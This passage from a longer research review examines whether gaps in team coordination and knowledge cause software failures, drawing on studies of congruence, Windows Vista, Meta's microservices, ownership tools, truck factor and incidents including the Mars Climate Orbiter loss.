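Files whose developers were more often in the same team were less likely to fail. In the storage project, the estimated probability of failure was 18.6% lower at the highest observed level of same-team congruence (0.42) than at the lowest (0.16), with other factors held at their averages. In the car project, the reduction was 7.6%, although congruence ranged more widely there, from 0.01 to 0.89. Sharing a site made a statistically significant difference to failures only in the car project. In the storage project, comments and chat were also associated with fewer failures.

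Higher congruence by team and by site was associated with faster work in both projects. The researchers counted only the days when a developer was actively assigned to a request, and adjusted for the request's size, the developers' experience and their teams' workload. Each measure of congruence had a small effect on its own, but together they were the second most important factor in shortening the work in the storage project and the third in the car project, behind various kinds of experience.

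These are correlations, and they could arise without any failure to communicate, because a difficult change would take longer, cause more defects and involve people from several teams. The statistical controls reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Such controls made a large difference in an earlier study of two departments at the telecommunications company Lucent. Herbsleb and Mockus found that change requests took 5 days on average when one site handled them and 12.7 days when several did. Once they controlled for the number of people involved, the size and severity of the change and how widely it spread through the code, working across sites no longer had a significant effect of its own.

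Congruence also leaves out conversations between people whose work has no recorded dependency. Cataldo and Herbsleb cite conflicting evidence on the value of these conversations. Wagstrom and colleagues found that they had no effect on how long open-source projects took to resolve defects. Sosa and colleagues studied the development of a complex product and found that such conversations tended to occur where parts depended on each other indirectly, and that they improved quality.

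### Coordination needs that keep moving

The coordination requirements calculated in the 2006 study were highly volatile and often crossed team boundaries. This had already cast doubt on whether a manager could solve the problem once, by drawing team boundaries around the files that depend on each other. Cataldo and Herbsleb followed these requirements month by month. An engineer on the storage project needed to coordinate with about 27 people in an average month, of whom about three were new since the month before. On the car project the figures were about 26 and five. In some months more than 30% of an engineer's coordination needs were new.

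Both companies had assigned every component to exactly one team, as Conway's law would suggest. Yet same-team congruence fell substantially over time in both projects, as new dependencies appeared that crossed team boundaries. The car company's long-established processes did not prevent this. So an organization can match its product at the start and gradually stop matching it, even if nobody changes the organization chart.

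In the storage project, 18 people, about 15% of the developers, made half of all the changes. They took on more of the work that crossed team boundaries, and over time they became good at reaching the right colleagues through chat and the tracker. The other developers used the same tools but never reached high congruence through them.

### Files that change together without calling each other

Cataldo and Herbsleb filled in the dependency matrix with what they call logical dependencies, which link files that have repeatedly changed as part of the same piece of work. Researchers can also use calls between files, the visible links that propagation cost is based on, but Cataldo and Herbsleb's earlier research had found logical dependencies much better at predicting who needed to coordinate.

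Logical dependencies also predict defects better than calls do. In *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures* (2009), Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues compared both with dependencies in the flow of work between people. All three made a file more likely to fail, but logical dependencies explained most of the variation, and calls mattered less than the flow of work.

Suppose the shop's price file stores prices with sales tax included, and a file that prints invoices treats them as tax-inclusive. Neither file calls the other, because both use the database. If Alice starts storing prices without tax, every invoice will be wrong. She will not find this dependency in a diagram of calls, or in the documentation unless somebody wrote the convention down. But if the version history shows that the two files have changed together six times, she has reason to speak to whoever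 looks after invoices.

The pattern of these dependencies matters as well as their number. In their 2013 study, Cataldo and Herbsleb measured how often the files that change with a given file also change with each other. The estimated probability of failure was 72% lower for the most tightly clustered files than for the least tightly clustered in the storage project, and 90% lower in the car project. These differences were far larger than those linked to congruence. One plausible reason is that a team can learn a compact group of files as a unit, whereas a programmer working on a file with ties to many unrelated places has to know about all of them.

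Version history is seriously limited as a warning because it shows only dependencies that somebody has already noticed. The first time the tax convention matters, the history contains no earlier joint change. If Alice changes the price file and forgets the invoices, the history records a change to one file, as if the two were independent. The link appears only after a customer complains and someone repairs both. Files that don't depend on each other can also change together, for example when a programmer updates the copyright notice in all of them.

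### Twenty-five projects with no measurable effect

The largest study of congruence contradicts the results from the two companies. *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) covers 25 open-source projects, including the data-processing systems Hadoop and Spark, most of them for five years or more. In each three-month window, the researchers identified pairs of developers who had changed the same file, or two files that depended on each other, and counted how many of these pairs had also communicated by e-mail or in the tracker.

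The balance between the two counts was not consistently related to a file's number of defects relative to its size, or to how many of its lines developers kept rewriting. The estimated effect was small and varied around zero, so more communication went with better code in one period and worse code in the next. The result was much the same whether the researchers defined dependencies by calls, joint changes or similar wording in the code's comments, and when they looked for effects one window earlier or later. Only the length of a file and the number of developers who worked on it consistently predicted its quality.

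The kind of project may explain the disagreement. Colfer and Baldwin noted that open-source developers can often coordinate by reading each other's changes, so they may not need to e-mail each other. The measurements also differ. Team membership serves as a proxy for all communication within a team, while a mailing list records only one channel. But in the storage project, comments and chat alone were associated with fewer defects, so incomplete records of conversation cannot fully explain the disagreement. Mauerer and colleagues also think their projects are unlikely to have relied heavily on private channels, though they concede that they may have missed something by ignoring the content of messages.

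The evidence that gaps in coordination harm software therefore comes mainly from a few companies. It is a reasonable guide for a firm whose programmers work to deadlines in assigned teams, but it does not establish a general law of software.

### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

Software quality can also depend on how many people and departments work on the same code. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tested this on Windows Vista, a Microsoft operating system written by several thousand engineers. Vista consisted of 3,404 binaries (files of machine code such as programs and libraries), built from more than 50 million lines of source code. The researchers calculated eight measures for each binary from the version history and the staff database. They illustrate the measures with an invented company of 100 people.

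| Measure for one binary | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Engineers who edited it and still work at the company | 32 |
| Engineers who edited it and have left | 0 |
| Number of edits | 250 |
| Depth in the hierarchy of the manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits | level 2 |
| That manager's staff as a share of the wider department | 7 of 30 |
| Share of edits made by that department | 200 of 250 |
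| Share of the editing engineers who report to that manager | 5 of 32 |
| Departments that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 |

The researchers expected fewer failures when a manager low in the hierarchy was responsible for most of the edits, because the people involved would then be close to each other and one person could approve decisions. They expected more failures when edits came from many people in many departments.

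The researchers fitted a statistical model to a random two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest would be prone to failure in the first six months after release. They repeated this 50 times. They also built models from measures programmers traditionally use for this purpose, and compared all the models by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that were flagged.

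| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests exercise | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Defects found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational measures did best on both counts, but their lead over the measures of change is modest, and some of it may have little to do with organization. The number of edits to a binary is both an organizational measure and one of the three measures of change. The number of engineers who edited a binary partly reflects how much work it needed.

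The study also does not test the mirroring hypothesis. Nagappan and colleagues did not compare ties between people with dependencies between the parts they worked on, or check whether engineers who needed to coordinate had done so. A binary could have scored well on all eight measures while its engineers ignored everyone whose code depended on theirs. The study shows that scattered editing was a good warning sign of failures in Vista. Reorganizing the engineers might not have prevented those failures, because the difficulty of the code may have both attracted editors from many departments and caused the failures.

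The study also uses "ownership" in a narrower sense than responsibility, inferring a binary's owner from who edited it. A manager whose staff made 76% of the edits counts as the owner even if nobody ever made that manager responsible for how the binary behaves.

### Distance between offices and distance in the hierarchy

In the same product, geography mattered much less. In *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared Vista binaries written mostly in one place with distributed binaries, for which at least a quarter of the changes came from outside the main location. The developers worked in 59 buildings on 21 campuses in Asia, Europe and North America. Distributed binaries had about 10% more failures, but the difference became negligible once the researchers allowed for the number of developers. They also checked whether managers had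 given remote teams the easier work, and found that the distributed binaries were about as complex as the others and changed about as often.

Distance may have done little harm because Vista's developers all worked for one company and had used the same tools and processes for years. One engineer typically made about half the changes to a binary, which would also have reduced the need for long-distance discussion. Other studies of distance have had mixed results. According to Bird and colleagues, Spinellis found little or no relation between distance and defects in the open-source operating system FreeBSD. Ramasubbu and Balan studied 42 projects and found lower quality and productivity in the more dispersed ones, although good quality management offset much of the effect.

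Together, the two Vista studies found that reporting lines predicted failures, while location added almost nothing. This is a reason for caution about tests of mirroring, which often treat a shared site as an organizational tie. In Vista, a test based only on the engineers' locations would have missed most of what the staff database showed.

Few researchers have repeated the organizational study elsewhere, perhaps because few companies release staff records. The closest study, *Putting it All Together* by Bird and others, combined the network of dependencies with the network of who had contributed to which component. It predicted failures in Vista and in Eclipse, an open-source program for writing software, with precision and recall of up to 85%. Information about contributors is therefore useful outside Microsoft too, although this study did not use the organizational study's eight measures.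 Mauerer and colleagues see no conflict between their result and successful predictions based on such networks. Good predictions from a mixture of network statistics do not by themselves show that communication between any two people improved the code.

### One service per team

Many companies now try to reduce the need for coordination by giving each microservice to one team. Li, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward Organizational Decoupling in Microservices Through Key Developer Allocation* that this popular advice is not commonly followed, because many developers contribute heavily to several services. They give no figure for how many companies follow it, and their evidence comes from one open-source project, ARC, which had 16 services, 61 contributors and 1,331 recorded changes between May 2020 and November 2024.

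They measure the resulting overlap as organizational coupling, much as Li and Janes did for Spinnaker. For one developer and two services, the formula is

coupling = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*) × *k*/(2(*n* − 1))

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of code the developer contributed to each service, *n* is the number of changes and *k* the number of switches. Suppose Bob makes two changes to the checkout and two to the catalogue, and contributes 100 lines to each service. If he alternates between them, he switches three times and the coupling is 100 × 3/6 = 50. If he finishes with the checkout before starting on the catalogue, he switches once and the coupling is about 17. The total for a project adds up all developers and all pairs of services.

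Li and colleagues classed ARC developers as key if they had worked with a large share of the files, were the only ones who had worked with certain files, or connected other developers. These key developers accounted for 97.7% of the coupling over the project's life. This is partly to be expected, since someone who works on most of a project will inevitably move between its services. The researchers found no clear correlation between a developer's scores on these measures and the amount of coupling that developer caused. Coupling fell sharply over the years, and the final year contributed about 1% of the total.

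Files that only one person had worked with show more clearly where knowledge lay. One developer had the largest share of these files in eight of the 16 services, including one tie with a colleague. In the service that runs surveys, that developer's share was 87%. Specialist knowledge of ARC was therefore not divided among 16 teams the way its code was divided into 16 services. Many of the project's key developers in 2023 no longer held that role a year later.

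Li and colleagues regard coupling as a cause of decay in the architecture and want tools that encourage developers to stay with their own services. That might make the services easier to change independently, but it could also remove the people best placed to notice that two services are built on conflicting assumptions. In the storage project, the developers who crossed team boundaries coordinated best. Testing whether reducing coupling helps would require data on failures, which the ARC study did not collect.

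### Conversations and knowledge outside the records

All these studies depend on records that people made for other purposes. In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) reconstructed the histories of ten recently closed defects at Microsoft to find out how much such records leave out. They began with the tracker, then read e-mails, documents and other electronic traces, and finally interviewed 26 people who had been involved. The tracker's entries were wrong or misleading in seven cases and incomplete in all ten. Even all the electronic traces they could find lacked important details in nine cases.

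An automated reading of the tracker found 103 events across the ten histories, while the full reconstructions contained 617. In the longest case, a customer-reported defect, the tracker showed 17 events and eight people, but the reconstruction contained 220 events and 41 people. Some of the missing information was in writing but had no formal link to the defect, so only a human reader could connect it. Other details, such as the reasons for a decision or the politics between departments, existed only in people's memories.

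Ten cases from one company cannot give a reliable error rate, and the researchers included the customer's case on purpose. In their survey of Microsoft staff, 10% of respondents said that the tracker gave the wrong reason for closing their most recent defect, but only 110 of the 1,500 people they asked replied. The omissions still matter for research on congruence, which Aranda and Venolia cite as an example of work relying on such traces. If Alice and Carol settle a question over lunch, a measure based on written messages will count this as a failure to coordinate. Random omissions tend to make a real effect look smaller. But if people phone mainly when a problem is serious, the omissions could distort the result in either direction. Cataldo and Herbsleb acknowledge that they had no records of telephone calls or e-mail, which were the main channels between sites in the car project.

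Records are an even weaker guide to understanding. In the Vista study, a binary carried over from an earlier version of Windows had 31 engineers on average, of whom only two had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the release before Vista. Another 15 had written code for some earlier version of Windows. These figures do not show whether those two engineers understood the binary, or whether anybody could have predicted how it would behave with the other 3,403 binaries. Li and colleagues' measure of broad knowledge comes closer to measuring understanding, but they calculate it from the files that a developer's changes and tracker entries lead to. An engineer who had read the code of all 16 services and could explain how they work together, but had never changed a file or handled a tracker entry, would score zero.

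## Field studies of what engineers know about large service systems

Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Backstitch* that no engineer at a company with thousands of microservices knows every service and every path a request can take through them. They are describing large systems like the one they work on, which runs a major video platform. Many programmers would agree, but the claim is background to their study and they did not test it.

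The claim that nobody understands a large service system could mean that nobody can list all its services, that nobody knows how they are connected, or that nobody can predict how they behave together. Someone could list an online shop's three parts and draw both connections between them, yet fail to foresee that the shop would sell a lamp the warehouse no longer had.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. A complete register would refute the claim about listing, even if nobody had memorized it. To test the claim about connections, researchers have to compare what people or records show with the calls that services actually make. Only the claim about behavior concerns knowledge of the whole, and to test it, someone has to predict what the system will do and check the predictions.

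### Listing the services

The most detailed count comes from *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023). It covers 22 months of logs ending on December 21, 2022, when 18,500 services were active, running as more than 12 million copies. Meta had a list of its services because the logs recorded every one in use.

The entries in the list did not all represent the same kind of thing. On an average day, about 60% of the names followed the same pattern and ended in a random number. Meta's engineers explained that these came from a platform for running machine-learning models, which gave each customer's model its own service name so that it could grow or shrink separately. A system for scheduling training jobs, by contrast, appeared as one service with more than 270,000 copies. Huye and colleagues called such entries ill-fitting. They had no systematic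 way to find them all, so they separated out only these two systems, whose entries distorted the results considerably. They called the remaining 7,400 services regular.

| | Ill-fitting services | Regular services |
|---|---|---|
| Active on December 21, 2022 | about 11,100 | 7,400 |
| Share that disappeared within a week | 54% | 7.7% |
| Share that existed for all 22 months | 0% | 40% |

Meta's teams introduced 180,000 new service names in this period and later retired about 90% of them. Most of this turnover came from the machine-learning platform, and the regular services were much more stable. There were still too many regular services for one engineer to learn, since studying one every working day would take almost 30 years.

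More recent figures are less detailed. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*, an overview from February 2025, reports on the order of 10,000 backend services and more than 100,000 changes a day to the settings of running software. In *KRCA*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more than 200,000 microservices at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Trial versions and copies in different regions inflate that total, so it does not mean Kuaishou's system is twenty times as complex as Meta's.

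The claim about listing is therefore true of human memory, but companies can keep a register of services. However, they lack an agreed definition of a service, so the register's length is a poor measure of how much there is to understand.

### Knowing how the services are connected

Large companies automatically record the path of many requests from service to service. These records, called traces, have gaps. When one program leaves work in a queue for another, the label that identifies the original request can get lost. The work still gets done, but it appears in the trace as if it had started by itself. In the shop, the warehouse would pack a parcel and nobody could tell from the traces which order it was for.

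On July 28, 2025, 673 of the 1,133 services that Dang and colleagues checked appeared to have at least one such break. Some of these may be false alarms, since only 15.6% of the 1,088 suspicious calls the researchers inspected had really lost their connection to a request. Slightly more than half had no user request behind them or were separate on purpose, and the rest had other explanations, such as mismatched settings. An AI system that repairs the breaks then cut their rate from about 20% to 9% of monitored calls in 112 days, so at least some of this ignorance can be remedied.

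Other companies' records have gaps too. Huye and colleagues examined three groups of requests at Meta. In one, 80% of the paths that reached a third level of calls ended there at a service the trace did not properly record. According to *Characterizing microservice architectures*, a project page from Tufts University's DOCC Lab, only about 58% of the traces in a 2021 dataset from the Chinese company Alibaba were free of inconsistencies, compared with 86% for 2022.

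Even the total number of connections can be uncertain. The study of Meta gives it as more than 180,000 in its summary of findings and as 393,622 in the detailed analysis. Either figure is a tiny fraction of the 342 million there would be if every service called every other. The median service called four others, so its engineers had only a few direct neighbors to learn about.

People may know the rough shape of a system without knowing every connection. Zabardast, Paudel and Gonzalez-Huerta (2026), in *The Dependency Black Hole*, studied a product made of 267 microservices at an unnamed company. They built a map of it from the code, records of the running system and the work tracker, and discussed the map with the teams every two weeks. Managers and senior developers consistently recognized the same few services, such as those that control access, as the center that much of the system depended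 on. Many other services had few connections. The discussions tested whether the map looked right to experienced people, which is an easier test than asking them to draw it from memory.

A map of calls also leaves out the unwritten conventions that belong to an interface. Meta (2026) reports that more than 50 AI agents read a data-processing system of over 4,100 files and documented more than 50 such conventions. For example, two modes of the system used different field names for the same operation, and anyone who swapped the names would get wrong results without an error message. Meta writes that none of this had been written down before, but some of it probably had been, because the agents had instructions to look for knowledge in code comments.

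Getting guidance on complex tasks in this system used to take about two days of research and conversations with engineers, and now takes about 30 minutes. So the knowledge already existed, but it was spread among different people, and a newcomer had to find them. Meta's preliminary tests measured how efficiently AI agents performed six tasks with the new notes, but not whether any engineer came to understand the system better.

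### Predicting how the services behave together

One engineer may be able to understand how a single feature works, even when no one can understand all 7,400 services in the system. When Meta's users opened their notifications, the median trace contained 498 calls but only 13 different services, and 99% of these traces contained no more than 39 services. For requests about advertisements, the median was two services and the maximum was 307. The true numbers are probably higher because the traces have gaps.

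Huye and colleagues also tested how well the name of a service and the function a request had called in it predicted which other services that function would call. Of the functions that called other services, between 72% and 82% each had one set of services that it called more than half the time. The name and function were a poor guide to how many calls there would be, or whether they would run one after another or at once. The number of calls matters because a service that normally makes ten may overload the services it calls when it makes ten thousand.

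Failures are harder to follow than normal requests. Jiang and colleagues traced the calls of individual functions to count the services between an alert and the service that had caused it. They found more than 10 in 36.3% of cases. In extreme cases, a single failure can involve more than 10,000 services. They counted services, not teams, so the study does not show how often a fault crosses a team boundary.

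Engineers can also miss a failure if they watch only a service's overall success rate. In one example from Kuaishou, a service has one function that receives 680,000 requests a second and another that receives 1,600. If the second function starts failing nine times out of ten, the overall success rate stays above 99%, even though every feature that relies on that function is breaking.

An AI system at Kuaishou now helps diagnose failures. In a test on 300 real failures, its first guess at the responsible service was right 88% of the time, and it has cut the average time to locate a cause by 77%. However, finding a cause after an alert is easier than predicting a failure, so these results do not show that anyone, human or AI, could predict one.

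In *The Substrate Collapse*, an essay on measuring programmers' knowledge, Wheeler (2026) proposes that better evidence of understanding a system would be the ability to predict what it will do with unseen inputs, locate where a given change belongs and explain why the design is as it is. Wheeler writes that researchers have measured how well individuals comprehend pieces of code, but that no instrument exists for measuring a whole team's understanding of a whole system. If that is right, the claim that nobody can predict how a large service system behaves is plausible but has not been properly tested.

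### What engineers report

Interviews can show where engineers notice the limits of their knowledge. *Identifying Critical Dependencies in Large-Scale Continuous Software Engineering* (2025) reports interviews with 17 members of nine software teams. Each team owned part of a customer-facing product and was relatively free to change it, but the teams often needed other groups to help them understand and check requirements, or to provide data or expertise. The interviewers asked directly about delays and obstacles, so the answers show what kinds of help teams need but not how often they need it.

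A larger survey suggests that engineers worry about losing knowledge of the parts of a system as well as the whole. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) analyzed answers from 269 engineers in many kinds of software project. The bus factor is the number of people who would have to be hit by a bus before the project stalled. In the year before the survey, 63% of respondents had worked on at least one project where they felt this number was at high risk of reaching zero, which the survey described as nobody understanding the code of a crucial part. They rated this the most important of seven problems of working in groups, though only the fourth most common.

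The researchers also interviewed 12 engineers, eight of whom had had to revive a project that nobody understood any more. This sometimes took up to six person-months, and some teams rewrote parts of the software from scratch. Colleagues who had left were of limited help because they tended to answer in general terms when their successors needed details.

These numbers probably overstate how common the problem is. The researchers advertised the survey on mailing lists, in chat groups and on social media, so it has no meaningful response rate, and people who had experienced the problem may have been more likely to answer. The survey also asked about perceived risk, and a project can continue for years while its engineers believe that one resignation would be disastrous.

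### Owners who move on

An engineer who does not understand a service can ask its owner, but only if the company knows who the owner is. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Facebook (now Meta). The paper uses "asset" for anything that needs an owner, such as a code file, a data table or a group of settings.

Facebook had procedures to prevent assets from having no owner. More commonly, the recorded owner was no longer the most suitable one. If Alice looks after the shop's price file and then moves to the marketing department, she is still the registered owner. She may be the only person who understands the file, but she no longer has the time, or perhaps the authority, to fix it. A reorganization can leave all of a team's assets with unsuitable owners at once. Ahlgren and colleagues note that the best candidates to own some assets may just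 have left the company.

Facebook's scale made it impractical to check every asset by hand. The company had many millions of files, and in one of its larger code repositories about 100,000 files were added, changed or deleted every day. Its roughly 100,000 scheduled data-processing jobs had about 10,000 changes of owner in four months. Many of these ownership changes came from a deliberate effort to correct the records, so they do not show how quickly ownership records normally go out of date.

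Facebook's engineers built a system called Ownesty to recommend owners. It works in several steps:

1. It collects signs of a relationship between people and assets, for example from logs of who has administered a database.
2. It often narrows the candidates to a shortlist of between 3 and 100 people or groups.
3. A statistical model ranks them, using what it learned from earlier cases in which people accepted or rejected a recommendation.
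4. People see the recommendation with an explanation, and can accept it, reject it or pass it to someone else. Their decisions become new training data.

The engineers preferred simple models, such as short decision trees, because somebody has to understand a recommendation before agreeing to it. They did not report how often the recommendations were right. They pointed out that ownership is partly negotiated, so two reasonable people may disagree about who should own an asset, even though they would agree about whether a picture shows a cat.

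The confirmation step matters because working on a program does not make someone its owner. If Bob repaired the shop's invoice program last week because its owner was on vacation, the logs would make him look like a good candidate. He may understand the program best, but nobody has made him responsible for it.

Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, who work at a security company, studied an organization in which nobody used the standard labels for recording who owned its cloud resources, such as databases and rented computers. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (2026), they used AI agents to search work records, code history and staff directories for people and teams connected to 100 of these resources.

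The researchers gave more weight to people who built or ran a resource than to people who had only mentioned it. With this weighting, the agents found 92% of the known owners, compared with 55% for a general-purpose AI agent that had not studied the organization's habits. There was no correct list of owners to compare with, so the "known owners" were those that either system found and the records confirmed. An owner whom both systems missed would not lower either score. The result shows that a company can often reconstruct who has worked on a resource, but not who would accept responsibility for it.

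### How many people could leave

Researchers have also tried to calculate from version histories how many departures a project could survive. They usually call this number the truck factor, which means the same as the bus factor. A widely used method, by Avelino and colleagues, starts by scoring each programmer's authorship of each file:

authorship = 3.293 + 1.098*F* + 0.164*D* − 0.321 ln(1 + *A*)

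Here *F* is 1 if the programmer created the file and 0 otherwise, *D* is the number of changes the programmer made to it, and *A* is the number made by everyone else. Suppose Alice created the shop's price file and has changed it ten times, while Bob has changed it three times. Alice scores about 5.6 and Bob about 3.0. To count as an author, a programmer must score above 3.293 and above three quarters of the file's highest score, so only Alice qualifies.

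The method then removes the programmer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and so on until more than half of the files have no author left. The number of programmers removed is the truck factor.

Wheeler reports that about two thirds of 133 popular code repositories had a truck factor of two or less by this method. *Invisible Labor* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which 57% of a sample of open-source projects had a truck factor of one and another 25% had a truck factor of two. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects with a simpler measure, the smallest number of developers who together made half the changes. That number was one in 96.5% of the projects. The sample presumably includes many small projects that only ever had one programmer, so it is a poor guide to large systems.

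A project with a low truck factor can survive the loss of its key developers. Jabrayilzade and colleagues cite a study of 1,932 open-source projects in which 16% had lost all their key developers. Other people continued the work in 41% of those cases. Some of the rest may have ended because nobody needed the software any more.

The truck factor is also a bad measure of knowledge of the whole system, and can even be higher when fewer people have that knowledge. Suppose the shop consists of ten files. If Alice is the only author of all ten, the truck factor is one. If ten programmers have written one file each, it is six, because six of them must leave before more than half the files lack an author. The second shop looks much safer by this measure, but it may have nobody who knows how a price gets from the catalogue to the invoice. A company that divides its services neatly among many teams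 could have a high truck factor for the same reason.

Authorship is an imperfect sign of knowledge even for a single file. In a comparison covering 35 open-source projects, Ferreira and colleagues found that about a third of the projects had key people who contributed mainly in ways other than authorship, such as reviewing code. Authors also forget what they wrote. When Jabrayilzade and colleagues asked how long it takes for knowledge of a file to fall by half, the median answer was four months, though respondents disagreed widely.

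AI-written code weakens the connection further. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) adapts the truck factor method to study how such code affects the estimates. Wheeler argues that the measures have lost their meaning. Programmers used to have to work out what a file should do in order to write it. A programmer who approves an AI agent's file may have studied it closely or not read it at all, and the version history looks the same either way. Wheeler thinks giving more weight to careful reviews would not solve this, because the history would still contain no evidence of what the reviewer understood.

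Wheeler offers no new data and probably overstates the case by calling the numbers meaningless, since people still write some code and review some of the rest carefully. But the argument leads to a testable prediction. If a system has a healthy truck factor but its teams do badly on comprehension tests, those teams should have trouble resolving failures, and the truck factor should not predict this.

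### Whether a monolith is easier to understand

A monolith can also be too large to understand, as Lewis and Fowler found, so if nobody understands a large service system, its division into services may not be the cause. Engineers did not build Windows Vista as a set of network services, yet no one could have read all of its code.

Meta's system includes something close to a monolith, a service called www. It is a single program built from code older than the company's microservices, and it offers 11,359 functions for other programs to call, while the median service offers one. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* describes the code that handles users' requests in similar terms. More than 10,000 developers make thousands of changes to it every working day, and the company releases a new version of all the code every three hours. Reading 2,000 changes at one minute each would take 33 hours,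 so no one person could read a day's changes in a day.

Services may make matters worse. *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (2026) cites a survey by Di Francesco and colleagues of companies that had moved to microservices, which found that the added complexity often exceeded that of a comparable monolith. Services run on many machines and often use different technologies. Meta's were written in 16 programming languages. Dang and colleagues add that a rule such as "keep every piece of work connected to its request" applies to the whole system, but each team must implement it in its own code, and nobody owns the complete path.

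Other evidence suggests that services do not always make a system harder to understand. One person can learn all of a service that has one or two functions, but can rarely learn all of a monolith. Some of the difficulties also occur without services. Work can lose its connection to a request inside a single program if one part leaves it in a queue for another. Meta keeps the code of all its projects in one repository, with few strict rules about who may change what, so its engineers can look up how another team's service works almost as they could in a monolith.

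Researchers could separate the effect of services from the effect of size by building the same shop as services and as a monolith, then asking engineers to predict what each version does when the last lamp is sold. None of the studies above did this, so the evidence comparing the two forms is thin. Existing systems are a poor substitute, because companies often adopt services after their software and staff have grown large. An engineer may find a company's 7,000 services harder to understand than the monolith they replaced simply because the system is bigger.

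## Incident investigations and failures between teams

Researchers have seldom asked engineers to predict how a large service system will behave, but failures often reveal what the engineers expected. An engineer may have installed a program because they expected it to affect one machine, or ignored an alarm because they thought it was false. An investigator can compare these beliefs with records of what the system did. Surveys don't allow this comparison, because engineers can report only the gaps in their knowledge that they have noticed.

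For example, the shop's catalogue team may honestly say in a survey that it understands how the checkout uses prices. If customers are overcharged after the team switches its prices from euros to cents, an investigator will find that the team did not know which unit the checkout expected.

### The STELLA workshop

On March 14 and 15, 2017, about 20 people from IBM, the online marketplace Etsy, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare incidents at the three companies. Ohio State researchers had spent the previous year observing work there. The report from their consortium, SNAFUcatchers, is titled *Winter storm STELLA*, after a snowstorm that stranded some of the participants. David Woods, an Ohio State professor who studies how people manage complex systems, supervised it.

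Each company's team presented one incident of its choice, and the other teams asked questions. The report does not identify which incident belonged to which company.

In the first incident, engineers wanted to set up a single test server. Their change to the installation instructions applied to every server, and an automatic process began installing an incompatible version of the web server Apache on several hundred machines. The engineers had believed that installing one server could not affect the others. The site kept running on a handful of machines whose automatic updates happened to be broken.

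In the second, a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test software stopped responding. It relied on a message queue hosted by an outside provider. The provider's console showed the queue as healthy, and the provider assured the engineers that nothing was wrong. The engineers moved to a new copy anyway, which solved the problem.

In the third, a server took minutes to carry out simple commands because a separate program that processed its logs had slowed down. The slowdown would normally have mattered little, but the company had also installed a program that recorded every command its operators typed, partly to help with later incident reviews. Each command had to wait while this program tried to write to the blocked log.

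Woods and the other participants describe these situations with a diagram divided by a "line of representation", with the running software below the line and the people above it. People never see or touch the software directly, so they infer what it is doing from the screens they see and the commands they type. Each person therefore works from a mental model that is incomplete and goes out of date as the system changes. In the second incident, the engineers could judge the queue only from a console that showed it as healthy.

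### Woods' theorem

The report opens with a statement it calls Woods' theorem, that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it "decreases rapidly". The report does not prove this or define a measure of complexity or accuracy, so the statement is not a theorem in the mathematical sense.

The incidents give the claim some support. In all three, experts were surprised by dependencies they had not known about or had not thought important, and a common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way." This is good evidence that experts' mental models have gaps, but not that the gaps grow with complexity, let alone rapidly, because nobody at the workshop compared the accuracy of people's models across simple and complex systems.

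A simple calculation makes the claim plausible. Suppose an engineer can learn 20 services thoroughly. In a system of 20 services, she knows both services in all 190 pairs. In a system of 200, she knows both services in 190 of the 19,900 pairs, or about 1%. With ten times as many services, her share of the pairs is about a hundred times smaller.

This calculation exaggerates the problem because most pairs of services never interact, as the figures from Meta showed. A rough model can also be accurate enough for its purpose. An engineer who doesn't know how the shop's checkout works can still predict that the shop will take no money while the checkout is down. How fast accuracy declines therefore depends on what people need to predict.

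### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite, was lost on September 23, 1999, when it passed too close to Mars. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated the spacecraft, and the contractor Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated it from Denver. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a file sent between them.

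The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressing on its solar panel gradually built up momentum in the wheels, so small thrusters had to fire from time to time to remove it. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to estimate the orbiter's path.

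The specification for this interface required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the file gave pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10, and the navigators' software treated it as 10 newton-seconds.

Format errors made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within about a week of starting to use it in April, the navigators had signs that it understated the effect of the thruster firings. They could not easily measure the error, because they could directly observe only motion toward or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed the orbiter mostly sideways.

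The navigators also lacked information that other people had. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than they expected, because the orbiter had a lopsided solar panel. The original plan was to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect, but systems engineers dropped the flip and nobody told the navigators. The navigators didn't learn until long after launch that the orbiter calculated the effect of each firing itself, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth.

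These gaps may have arisen partly because the navigators assumed the orbiter closely resembled an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical panels. Woods (2019) observes in *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise* that old models persist long after they stop applying. The spacecraft team did not understand what the navigators were worried about.

| Closest approach to Mars | Altitude |
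|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, on September 15 | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Lowest estimate about an hour before arrival | 110 km |
| Minimum the orbiter was thought able to survive | 80 km |
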